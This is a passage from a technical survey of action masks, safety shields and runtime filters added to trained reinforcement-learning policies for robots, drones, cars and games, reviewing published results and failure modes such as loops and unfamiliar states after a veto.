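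A mask that encodes the rules of a game only removes moves the game would reject anyway, and a programmer can check it against the game's code. A mask can also encode a person's judgment that a possible action is unwise or unsafe. These two kinds of rule are easy to mix up. The mask for the simpler version of Craftax forbids crafting without materials, which is impossible, and walking into lava, which is possible but ends the game. The judgment about lava is clearly right, but other such judgments are less certain.

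*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested masks based on business rules of thumb. In one task, a policy could switch off an air conditioner three times a day to keep power use below a limit of 1.24. Without a mask, it failed in all 100 test runs. When the mask allowed switching off only at a forecast of 1.20 or more, it succeeded every time with perfect forecasts and 34 times with the least accurate ones. Much of this improvement came from the human rule itself, which left the policy few moments to choose from.

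In another task, a policy ordered stock, and the masks kept its orders either close to the amount given by a standard formula or at least that large. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, the masks lowered total costs by 2% to 5%. When the two cost the same, the formula was a poor guide, and the masks raised costs by 9% to 16% if delivery times were unpredictable.

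Judgments can also contradict each other. Stappert and colleagues' third task was to sort cars by color before painting, using a storage area with several lanes. One mask allows only retrieving a car of the current color whenever there is one, and another allows only storing a matching car in an empty lane. Together, they can forbid every action, so the researchers applied the second mask only when the first forbids nothing. Their mask against impossible moves always applies, like Berzack and Katz's hard blocks.

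If a mask for game rules wrongly allows a move, the game rejects it. If a safety mask wrongly allows an action, somebody may get hurt. Either kind of mask can also forbid a good action by mistake, and training doesn't reveal this error because the policy never tries the action.

*CAMEL* (2025) reduces this problem by applying its mask only part of the time. A language model writes a rough policy, and the mask keeps the learner's actions within a set distance of that policy's output. When the mask is off, the learner can discover better actions. Turning the mask off works for advice that may be wrong, but a safety rule on a real machine has to apply at every step. The rule's author has to look for wrongly forbidden actions another way, such as by testing forbidden actions in a simulator.

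## Rules added after training and their measured effects

Engineers often have a trained network that works well enough, but they need it to behave differently in some situations and don't want to retrain it. Ashrov and Katz wrote rules for two such networks, the congestion controller Aurora and a policy that steers the Turtlebot robot, without changing either network.

### A new mode for Aurora

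Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data, and its training rewards high throughput, short delays and few lost packets. A low-priority sender, such as a background download, should instead give way when other traffic needs the connection, so Ashrov and Katz added a mode for this. Aurora still proposes a change to the sending rate at every step, but while the mode is on, a modifier scenario (a rule that can replace a proposed action) substitutes a lower rate. In simulator runs, the sender yielded bandwidth to other traffic without any change to Aurora's neural network.

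Retraining Aurora to behave this way would have required a new reward and perhaps a second network. The rule is almost certain to lower the sending rate, so the harder questions for an engineer are how much of the freed bandwidth the other traffic can use and how quickly the sender recovers afterwards. Aurora also bases its decisions on measurements of its own recent traffic. In the new mode, those measurements result from a rate imposed by the rule, so they may be unlike anything in its training.

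### Redrawing unlikely actions on the Turtlebot

Ashrov and Katz tested a rule on several trained agents whose task was to steer a Turtlebot robot through a maze to a target without hitting anything. The agents' success rates ranged from 4% to 96%. They ran each agent from 100 random starting points, with and without the rule, and counted collisions, solved mazes and steps. The agents generally did better with the rule.

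The rule in this comparison rejects any action to which the network gave a low probability and draws again, without considering obstacles. Suppose the network gives "forward" a probability of 60%, "left" 30% and "right" 10%. A threshold of 20% removes "right" and raises the others to 67% and 33%. A threshold of 50% leaves only "forward", the greedy choice. The rule therefore makes the robot's choices closer to greedy, and that alone may explain some of the gain. Santana's pole-balancing policies also did much better when they chose greedily. Running the same Turtlebot agents greedily would show how much the rule adds.

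The results therefore don't measure how much a rule that blocks turns toward a nearby wall would help. With 100 starts per agent, chance also affects the results. If an unchanged agent that solves half its mazes is run on two independent sets of 100 starts, its scores will typically differ by about seven mazes. Agreement across agents is better evidence than any single agent's result.

A low probability may also be a poor sign of danger. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested how well different signals predict a collision within the next three steps, using six networks that guide a simulated robot through homes according to written instructions. They measured the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen risky decision above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Signals from the networks' own scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67, compared with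 0.76 to 0.83 for the distance to the nearest obstacle and 0.86 to 0.98 for a record of where the robot had already been blocked. These networks differ from the Turtlebot's, but the comparison supports basing rules on sensors rather than on the network's confidence.

### A collision guard with its parts measured separately

Pham and colleagues then wrote such a rule layer by hand. It vetoes only forward steps, in two cases:

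- The stall veto applies when the robot tries to move forward from a position and heading at which an obstacle has already stopped it.
- The depth veto applies when the depth cameras show less than 5 centimeters of clearance at the end of the step.

After a veto, the guard turns the robot to the nearest heading that looks clear, moves it one step and returns control to the network. If the network has already planned to stop, the guard lets it stop instead. After three depth vetoes in a row, the guard lets further suspicious steps through until the network proposes a clear one, since a robot that never moves can't finish its task.

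The table compares the same 1,839 episodes with and without the guard. An episode counts as a success if the robot stops within 3 meters of its goal.

| Network | Success | Success without any collision | Collision steps per episode | Steps chosen by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 | 8.4% |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 | 9.8% |
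| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 | 20.1% |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 | 18.4% |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 | 11.7% |

Depending on the network, the guard turned 173 to 601 failed episodes into successes and 18 to 62 successful episodes into failures.

Most of the added successes come from robots that would otherwise have kept pushing against the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues tested this on ETP-R1 by removing one veto at a time. With only the stall veto, which blocks this repeated pushing, success was 57.6%, about the same as with the whole guard, but collision-free success stayed at 29.1%, the same as without a guard. The depth veto, which uses the depth cameras, accounts for the gain in collision-free success. With only that veto, collision-free success reached 39.2%, the same as with the whole guard, while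 overall success rose only to 52.9%.

The gain in success also depends on how the simulator handles collisions. In these runs, an obstacle stops the robot completely, but most published results for such networks let the robot slide along obstacles. With sliding on, the guard changed success by less than one percentage point in either direction, which could be due to chance. It still raised collision-free success by 4 to 12 points.

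Better sensing could improve the guard further. When Pham and colleagues gave ETP-R1's guard perfect information about where the robot could move, collision-free success rose to 61.3%. They haven't tested the guard on a physical robot.

### Traffic and moving hazards

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) added a layer of rules to a network that had learned to drive from 300 hours of human driving. The network proposes a path for the next few seconds. The rules check whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path breaks traffic law, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a check fails, the car takes the most similar acceptable path from a list of candidates, which includes keeping its speed, following at a distance and making an emergency stop.

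In simulations based on recorded traffic, the rules changed the number of events per 1,000 miles as follows:

| Event | Network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The rules made the car safer and smoother but more hesitant. Collisions fell by 95%, to one every 217 miles, which would still be far too many for a real car. The simulation probably overstates the danger somewhat, because it counts passing within 5 centimeters of anything as a collision, and the simulated road users can brake but not swerve. Vitelli and colleagues also drove a real car with this system in downtown San Francisco, but the results in the table come from the simulator.

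*EvoPlan* (2026) separates collisions by cause for a policy that navigates a robot among moving people. Adding a shield reduced the share of 1,839 episodes that ended in a collision from 37.8% to 18.5%. Collisions in which the robot moved toward a person in front of it fell by 82%, because stopping would have prevented them. Collisions in which the person's path crossed the robot's from the side or from behind fell by only 35%, because a rule that can veto only the robot's own movements has less influence over them.

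*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. Overall task success, which also counts tasks completed with a collision, was 62.9% without the shield and 61.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

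A rule's author can also fit the rule to the test cases by accident. *Aero-VPA* (2026) guards against this in tests of a learned controller that flies a drone between trees. The researchers used only one of the five missions in each world to revise the shield, so the other four provide a fairer test. For one version of the network, the shield raised success in the densest worlds from 4 to 28 of 60 missions. Many missions that had ended in collisions now ended in timeouts, because the drone stayed safe but didn't arrive in time.

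### Rules extracted from the network itself

People wrote the rules described so far. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method in which software extracts the rules from the trained policy and people contribute only general facts about the environment, such as its symmetries.

In this method, software first records the policy's choices over 600 episodes and searches them for patterns, such as "when there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction, the policy avoids going north" in PAC-Man. It then applies symmetries that people have supplied, for example rotating this rule in 90-degree steps to get the equivalent rules for east, south and west. Finally, the software runs the policy with each group of rules and keeps the groups that raise the reward.

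Some rules recommend an action and others forbid one. If exactly one recommendation applies, the program enforces it. If no recommendation applies, or if recommendations conflict, the program blocks the forbidden actions and takes the highest-scoring action that remains. If the rules forbid every action, it picks one at random, which would be a poor fallback for safety rules.

The symmetries help because a policy may have learned the right decision for one direction but not for the others. Tappler and colleagues compared adding the rules with training for twice as long. The table gives average rewards for some of their eleven environments.

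| Environment | Original policy | Original policy with rules | Policy trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small maze | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| PAC-Man, original maze | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging onto a highway | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 777 | 499 |

Adding rules gave a higher reward than training longer in all eleven environments. Keeping only rules that raised the reward favors rules that did so by chance, but most gains are much larger than the statistical uncertainty. In the original PAC-Man maze, for example, the reward rose by 423, with standard errors of 52 before the rules were added and 29 after.

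The driving results are harder to interpret. Tappler and colleagues also tried randomly generated rules of similar length and number. In three of the five driving environments, a random group of rules was more likely to raise the reward significantly than a group derived from the policy. This suggests those driving policies were so weak that many arbitrary changes improved them. The researchers measured reward, not crashes or how often the rules stepped in, so the results don't show whether the cars drove more safely.

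### Looking a few frames ahead in Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) studies a shield that has no formula for how the game works. The researchers wrote 42 safety requirements for 31 Atari games and tested six trained agents on them. In Assault, for example, the player shouldn't overheat the gun by firing too often, and in Double Dunk the player shouldn't step out of bounds. All six agents violated 24 of the requirements, and only four held for every agent.

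Before each move, the shield simulates the next few steps in the game's emulator and checks whether the agent's preferred action can lead to a safe sequence. If it can't, the shield checks the agent's next choice. If no action leads to a safe sequence, the shield allows the agent's original choice, so it never causes a deadlock but doesn't guarantee safety.

With the shield, the number of requirements that held for every agent rose from four to nine. The nine include all four "shallow" requirements, which a player can satisfy by reacting at most ten frames before a violation. But the number that no agent satisfied fell only from 24 to 22. The longer version of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, which has 43 requirements, breaks down the results for two agents with a five-step shield. Each agent played from 30 different starts per requirement. Both with and without the shield,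 one agent violated 26 of the requirements in every run, and the other violated 21 in every run.

Many of these failures begin long before the shield can detect them. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. Looking further ahead soon requires too much computation, because each step allows up to 18 actions. Five steps allow up to 1.9 million sequences, and each additional step can multiply that by 18. The shield usually avoids searching them all by simulating the agent's own choices first and exploring alternatives only if those choices lead to a violation.

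The shield raised the average game score only slightly. This helps explain why training didn't remove the violations, since an agent that avoided them would have earned little more. The study doesn't report how often the shield changed an action. Its results are also hard to transfer to a robot, which can't test its next move exactly in an emulator and then rewind.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

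A shield that checks every decision takes time even when the network is right. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried to save that time by proving in advance where the network can't make a mistake. Their main test was Particle World, in which an agent crosses a flat area with obstacles to reach a target.

Researchers trained more than 250 agents and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 trials, but mathematical verification found inputs that would make each one choose an unsafe action. In a further evaluation, run without a shield, the agents collided in 0.21% to 0.62% of runs. The collision-free trials are consistent with these rates, because even an agent that collides in 0.62% of runs has a 54% chance of completing 100 without a collision.

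A full shield brought collisions to zero and changed between 5.3% and 11.0% of actions, depending on the agent. It also made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute. Corsi and colleagues reduce this cost in several steps:

1. A program divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and samples points in each. It sorts the regions into those that seem safe and those that contain a mistake, and splits unclear regions further.
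2. The verification tool Marabou tries to prove that the network makes no mistake anywhere in the regions that seem safe. If it finds a mistake, the program marks that region as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there are around 60,000, into fewer, larger ones. This may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. During operation, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and runs the shield only if it does.

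The table compares this method with a shield that runs at every step. In Mapless Navigation, a simulated robot finds its way using only its own sensors. An overhead of 4× means the computation takes four times as long as with the network alone.

| Task | Overhead, full shield | Share of steps with the shield on, new method | Overhead, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31× to 40× | 29% to 45% | 13× to 22× |
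| Mapless Navigation | 4.4× to 4.8× | 1% to 62% | 1.5× to 3.6× |

In Particle World, the new method keeps the full safety guarantee. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped the second step to save time, so the guarantee is only statistical. The proofs took about two hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors, and retraining the network invalidates them. The evaluation doesn't include how often the shielded agents reached their targets.

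### How much delay a rule adds

An overhead ratio such as 40× depends on the network as much as on the rules. If a small network takes 0.1 milliseconds per decision, a fortyfold increase still brings the total to only 4 milliseconds. The guard by Pham and colleagues takes 8.5 milliseconds per step, but this is only 14% of the total time because ETP-R1 is a much larger network. For an engineer, the useful figure is the longest delay in milliseconds, compared with the time available for a decision, because a rare slow check can finish too late to prevent a crash even when the average delay is short.

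Corsi and colleagues also gave their shield 1,000 logical formulas per task, and a shorter specification would have reduced the overhead. A few simple conditions, such as the rule against empty slots in DeepRM, should add almost no overhead.

Rules that are easy to make are also useful baselines for rules that take more work, as the stall veto was for the full guard and random rules were for LEGIBLE. The studies of Atari games and Particle World mainly compare a shield with no shield or with another version of itself. A single rule that stops a Particle World agent near an obstacle might prevent most collisions, and without a comparison against such a rule, an engineer can't tell how much safety the 1,000 formulas add.

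## Blocked policies in states they never trained on

Pham and colleagues' collision guard helped far more often than it hurt, but some episodes failed that would have succeeded without it. Even a rule that vetoes only bad steps can cause a failure, because after the veto the policy has to continue from a state that may never have occurred in its training.

### How one veto changes the rest of an episode

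Let p_t(s) be the probability that the system is in state s at step t. If the policy π acts alone, then

p_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s p_t(s) Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

where T is the transition probability. Over an episode of H steps, the policy visits state s with frequency

d(s) = (p_0(s) + p_1(s) + … + p_{H−1}(s)) / H.

A rule layer turns each proposed action b into an executed action F(s, b). The system then follows a different policy,

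π′(a | s) = the sum of π(b | s) over all b for which F(s, b) = a.

Replacing π with π′ in the first formula gives new state frequencies d′. The network is unchanged, but its inputs now come from d′.

Suppose the rule layer steps in with probability ε at each step until its first intervention. Up to that point, runs with and without the rules are identical if they use the same random draws. The chance of at least one intervention in H steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^H, and the expected share of steps that come after the first one is

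1 − (1 − (1 − ε)^H) / (εH).

With ε = 1% and H = 200, 87% of episodes contain an intervention, and 57% of all steps come after one. A rule layer that initially changes one action in a hundred can therefore affect more than half of the states the policy visits.

This is a worst case, because the system may soon return to familiar states. Suppose every intervention leads to an unfamiliar state, and the system returns with probability ρ at each step. In the long run it spends ε / (ε + ρ) of its time in unfamiliar states. With ε = 1%, that is 9% for ρ = 10% and 50% for ρ = 1%. The policy may also propose more forbidden actions there. If the rules intervene on 20% of unfamiliar steps, the overall intervention rate is 2.7% for ρ = 10% and 10.5% for ρ = 1%. An engineer who tests the rules on recordings of the policy acting alone would measure only 1%.

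These rates are invented, and many interventions don't lead to unfamiliar states. A policy trained by trial and error makes many mistakes during training, so it may already have trained on the states a veto leads to. A policy trained to imitate skilled people is probably more vulnerable, because its training data contains few mistakes.

### When the second-best action means little

Many rule layers replace a blocked action with the one that has the next-highest score, but training does little to refine that score. If the policy picks "forward" 99.8% of the time in some state and two other actions 0.1% each, it tries each of those two about once in a thousand visits. Their ranking may be left over from early training or from updates in other states. In Craftax, for example, training without a mask made "descend" very unlikely even on staircases.

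Some methods score an action by estimating the return that follows if the policy can take any action afterwards. Even when learned perfectly, these scores can lead to bad choices once a rule blocks an action. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for going through the doorway in front of it, and γ = 0.99. Going forward scores 10, waiting one step and then going forward scores 9.9, and reaching the same reward 20 steps later by a detour scores 8.2. If a rule permanently blocks the doorway, waiting has the highest remaining score. The robot waits, gets the same scores again and keeps waiting, although the detour would have reached the reward.

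In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared ways to choose a substitute for a blocked action, using a simulated car that follows another as closely as it can without crashing. They trained one policy without a shield, added a shield afterwards, and varied how it chose among the safe actions. They trained another with the shield on from the start.

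| Version | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Safe action with the policy's highest score | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Choice optimized for few interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Choice optimized for low cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Shield on during training too | 6,912 | not applicable |

The policy's own ranking did no better than a random choice. This fits the idea that its lower scores meant little, but the evidence is weak because the car can only speed up, keep its speed or slow down, which leaves at most two actions after a veto.

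In the last two rows, optimizing the substitute for cost saved only 5%, while training with the shield on saved 39%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the policies' actions on steps where the shield doesn't intervene.

### When the policy undoes the correction

Suppose a robot's goal lies several cells straight ahead, but a crate stands in the next cell. The robot's policy trained in empty rooms, where it learned to face the goal and move forward. A rule blocks "forward" when the next cell is occupied and replaces it with the allowed action that has the highest score.

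| Step | Robot faces | Score of forward | Score of left turn | Score of right turn | Blocked | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | forward | left turn |
| 2 | west | 1 | 0 | 5 | none | right turn |
| 3 | north | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | forward | left turn |

Step 3 is the same as step 1. If the policy has no memory and chooses greedily, the robot turns left and right forever. Every step is safe and the rules never block all the actions, so neither a safety check nor a deadlock search finds a fault.

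A policy that samples its actions would eventually escape. When the robot faces west, "forward" has a softmax probability of 1.8%, and one step west gets it around the crate. Escaping takes about 56 attempts on average, or roughly 110 steps.

Control engineers call a similar effect chattering. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) describe it as a controller repeatedly choosing actions that would violate a constraint and a safety filter repeatedly stopping them, which makes the motion jerky and inefficient. They flew a small drone using a policy trained without a filter, and it followed its path poorly when the filter was added. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly, but it was also penalized for each correction during training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

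Some loops end by chance. In a task that Carr and colleagues call Refuel, a robot with unreliable movement has to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield makes the robot turn back and recharge before it gets too far from a recharging station, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal. In very short episodes the shielded robot never got there, while an unshielded one often did in under 13 steps by risking running out of fuel. The shielded robot's disadvantage faded in longer episodes.

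### Resting points that a safety filter creates

With continuous actions, the robot can stop instead of turning back and forth. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and a wall runs along x = 3 from y = −5 to y = 5. A simple controller sets the robot's velocity to (−x, −y), which points at the goal, and a filter removes any movement into the wall.

A robot that starts at (6, 1) reaches the wall at (3, 0.5), where the controller outputs (−3, −0.5) and the filter reduces this to (0, −0.5). The robot then slides along the wall toward (3, 0), where the controller outputs (−3, 0) and the filter reduces this to (0, 0). If somebody pushes the robot a little to one side, it slides back. A small round obstacle in the same place would trap only a robot that approached it exactly head-on, because any other robot would slide along its surface and past it.

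Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that such traps exist for a common type of safety filter. A control barrier function is a formula that is positive in safe states, and the filter limits how fast its value may fall. Reis and colleagues derived the conditions under which a resting point away from the goal attracts the system. This can happen even when the equations of motion are linear and the only obstacle is convex (dent-free). *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) extends the analysis to unbounded paths and to limit cycles, which are loops the system repeats forever.

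Some of these traps are avoidable. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives the location of every possible resting point and a modified filter that removes all the unwanted ones inside the safe region and some on its edge. The method needs a second formula, whose value falls as the system approaches its goal. Neural networks don't come with such a formula, so the proofs don't carry over directly to learned policies. But the cancellation doesn't depend on where the proposal comes from, so a network that always steers straight at the goal would get stuck at the same wall.

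### When the policy has learned no way back

A policy can also fail after a correction without repeating itself or stopping. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured this most clearly in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, where they ran the same trained policies under two kinds of filter. The policies controlled a robot arm and had learned from human demonstrations recorded without a filter. One filter used a control barrier function to push the arm away from moving objects. The other kept the arm on its planned path and only slowed or stopped it.

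| Test | No filter | Filter that pushes the arm away | Filter that brakes on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three simulated tasks | 70% | 4% | 69% to 72% |
| Real robot sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 43% | 80% |

The simulated figures come from 100 runs per task and the real-robot figures from 30 runs. Without a filter, every run on the real robot broke the safety requirement at some point, so the system behind the 77% figure wasn't usable.

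In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also plotted the path of the robot's hand over the area covered by the demonstrations. Braking kept the hand inside this area, but the filter that pushed the arm away often moved the hand out of it, and the policy then struggled to recover.

This supports the explanation based on unfamiliar states, but the filters also differ in how they calculate danger and how much distance they keep. A cleaner test would place the arm in the same unfamiliar positions with nobody nearby and no filter running. If the policy still failed, the positions would be the cause.

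### Histories that never occurred in training

Some policies receive their own past actions as input or carry memory from step to step. For these, a veto can create a history that was impossible in training. Suppose the robot at the crate also receives its last action. If the program records the proposed action, "forward", the record doesn't match the camera image, because the robot turned. If it records the executed action, "left turn", the policy receives a move it would not have made there.

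Policies without an explicit memory can have the same problem if their inputs reflect past actions, as Aurora's traffic measurements do.

Römer and colleagues reduced the problem on their real robot by leaving speed out of the policy's inputs. The network receives camera images and joint angles, so slowing down doesn't by itself produce an unfamiliar input. They didn't measure how much this choice helped. The harm from impossible histories is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't isolate it.

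### Recoverability in changed surroundings

A filter that checks only the present distance to obstacles can let a robot into a place where it no longer has room to stop, as the one-step rule did with the car. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, therefore check recoverability, meaning whether a fixed backup maneuver could still bring the robot to safety. Their robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2, and its backup maneuver is braking. Ten times a second, the policy proposes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The filter then works as follows:

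1. It measures the distance to obstacles in 120 directions with a laser scanner.
2. It predicts where the robot would be at 20 moments over the next four seconds if it braked.
3. It calculates a safety margin c for every direction and moment, 2,400 in total, and adds margins for the present and for the end of the maneuver.
4. It merges them into a single number, −(1/κ) · log Σ exp(−κc). This is a smooth version of the minimum that never exceeds the smallest margin, and a larger κ brings it closer to that margin.
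5. It makes the smallest correction that, according to its model, keeps this number from falling below zero.

This filter accounts only for braking, so it may reject a command that would be safe if the robot swerved. A computed shield accounts for every possible way to stay safe.

Cinun and Hu trained policies on five maps with round obstacles and tested them on three others. The first had more obstacles, the second had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of different sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. The table shows success rates over 500 episodes per map. All the filters were on during both training and testing.

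| Version | More obstacles | Narrower passages | New shapes and tighter gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter for present safety | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| Filter for recoverability, using a solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

Using a solver to check recoverability raised the success rate by 27 to 34 percentage points over checking only present safety. SAFTER replaces the solver with a direct formula, which made the filter more than twice as fast. Neither version was better on all three maps. On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one layout and 23 of 30 on another. The best competing methods succeeded in 19 and 5 trials, respectively, but the comparison didn't include the solver version.

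On the third map, 38.6% of SAFTER's runs still ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The mathematical guarantee covers a simplified model of the robot that the filter corrects continuously. It doesn't cover hidden obstacles, errors in how the legs follow commands, or the time between checks.

A good filter doesn't make up for a badly trained policy either. When Cinun and Hu kept SAFTER's filter but trained the policy with a cruder calculation of the filter's effect, success on the third map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

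These tests measure how well a policy and its filter work together in new surroundings, not what happens when a filter is first added to a trained policy. Cinun and Hu tested the reverse by switching the filter off on the training maps. SAFTER's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 95.1%, while the rate for the filter that checks present safety fell from 90.1% to 76.6%. The SAFTER policy had evidently learned to avoid most situations that need a correction.

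### Switching between separately trained policies

Some systems hand control to another learned policy instead of correcting a single action, so the second policy starts from states that the first one produced. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can hurt performance in a simulated task where two robot arms insert a peg into a hole.

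They trained four policies separately, each on the whole task from the standard starting position. In testing, a timer switched control to the next policy every 62 steps of a 500-step episode. An episode counted as a success only if the peg was in the hole at the end. For comparison, they gave a single policy the same total amount of training.

The single policy reached a peak success rate of 95.0%, averaged over four training runs, while the rotating policies reached 3.3%. The rotating policies often got the peg into the hole but didn't keep it there. They still held the goal position at the end of 2.3% of the episodes in which they reached it, compared with 73.4% for the single policy.

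Part of this gap could arise because each rotating policy got only a quarter of the training steps. Qin and colleagues therefore reran the rotating policies with one change. Once the peg was in the hole, the policy in charge kept control until the end. The robot then held 32 of the 56 goals it reached, up from 4 of 58, and overall success rose from 3.3% to 26.7%.

The policies were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that switching caused much of the loss. But the next policy may have failed because it had a different way of doing the task and pulled the peg out to start over, not because the state was unfamiliar. The evidence also comes from one task, and the two versions started from different random positions.

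### Fallback controllers that keep control

The robot would get past the crate if the fallback turned left and also moved one cell before returning control, as Pham and colleagues' guard does. But if the obstacle were a wall five cells wide, the policy might steer the robot straight back to it.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give a standard formula for switching to a backup controller. If S is the set of states from which the system can stay safe, then

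executed action = the policy's action if the predicted state lies in S, and the backup's action otherwise.

This formula has no memory, so control can pass back and forth at every step. Engineers can use two thresholds instead, so that the backup could take control 1 meter from a wall and return it at 2 meters. That prevents rapid switching, but if the policy still heads for the wall, the robot shuttles between 1 and 2 meters from it.

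The condition for returning control therefore matters more than how long the fallback keeps it. Qin and colleagues point to the theory of options, which describes a skill by where it may start, how it acts and when it ends. Their rotating policies used a timer instead of an ending condition. A good ending condition for a fallback would be that the robot has passed the obstacle, or at least reached a state from which the policy has succeeded in tests.

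Doing nothing is often a poor fallback. Qin and colleagues also built a shield that replaced the whole action with zeros whenever the robot's hand was in a forbidden zone, which they had mistakenly placed in the middle of the workspace. Such a rule also blocks the hand from moving back out of the zone. The shield discarded between 75% and 100% of actions on each task, and the robot completed none of the six tasks. Without the shield, it had succeeded on only one task, in 2% of runs, so the discarded actions are stronger evidence against the shield than the failures are. On five tasks the shield also removed at least 98% of safety violations, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test that counted only violations.

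### Earlier and gentler corrections

Braking on the planned path worked for Römer and colleagues because it delays the arm without taking it off that path. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to cars. Its filter keeps the planned steering and changes only the acceleration, partly because a swerve could push the car into the next lane.

This suits obstacles that move out of the way, but if a crate is in the path, the robot brakes in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving objects and left planning around fixed ones to future work.

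A filter can also correct the policy before the danger is close. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe one that predicts the policy's next M proposals and minimizes

Σ w(j) · ‖π(z_j) − u_j‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1,

subject to the safety constraints. Here z_j is the predicted state j steps ahead, u_j is the action the filter plans for it, and w(j) sets how much that step counts. With M = 1, this is the usual smallest correction to the current action. With a larger M, the filter can make a small change now to avoid a large one later. It needs a model of the system and a prediction of what the policy will do, and both may be less accurate in unfamiliar states.

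Gentler corrections may be more frequent, so a low intervention rate isn't always a good sign. In Brorholt and colleagues' car test, the version with the fewest interventions had the highest cost, and the one with the most had the lowest cost of the four that added the shield after training.

### Detecting loops and calling a person

A program can detect the loop at the crate by counting how often the robot returns to the same cell and heading with the same action blocked. If it triggers at the third occurrence, it detects the loop at step 5. With continuous positions, the program has to group nearby states, because the exact numbers may never repeat. It could also check for a lack of progress, such as 50 steps without getting closer to the goal, but a necessary detour would trigger a false alarm.

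Detection helps only if the system then acts differently. It could draw a random allowed action, start a fallback that keeps control for longer, or ask a person. These designs are reasonable to try, but no experiment in this section measures how well they work.

Handing over to a person works best when the system can wait safely. A warehouse robot, for example, can stop in an aisle until an operator responds. The number of calls also matters. If 100 robots each get stuck once an hour and each case takes an operator two minutes, the robots need more than three operators working without a break.

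## What a learning algorithm does when its actions are changed

When a rule is active during training, the system sometimes executes an action the policy didn't choose, and the learning algorithm has to learn from those steps. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) identifies which algorithms adapt to the rule and which learn as if it didn't exist.

A Markov decision process has no place for a rule layer, because it assumes that the system executes whatever the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt add one function to it and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process:

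(S, A, T, P_A, r, γ).

The new part, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the policy is π. Without rules, it equals π(a | s).

If C(s) is the set of actions that a blocking rule allows in state s, the rule becomes

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is in C(s), and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. Suppose a delivery cart at a crossing can go fast, go slowly or stop, and its policy gives these actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A rule that blocks "fast" changes them to 0%, 60% and 40%, the same rescaling that an action mask performs. A rule that replaces "fast" with "stop" gives 0%, 30% and 70%.

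P_A depends on the whole policy, not just on the action it proposes, so the model can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator or inspects the network's internal activity before letting it act. It also covers unintended changes, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out some commands.

### Three responses to the same rule

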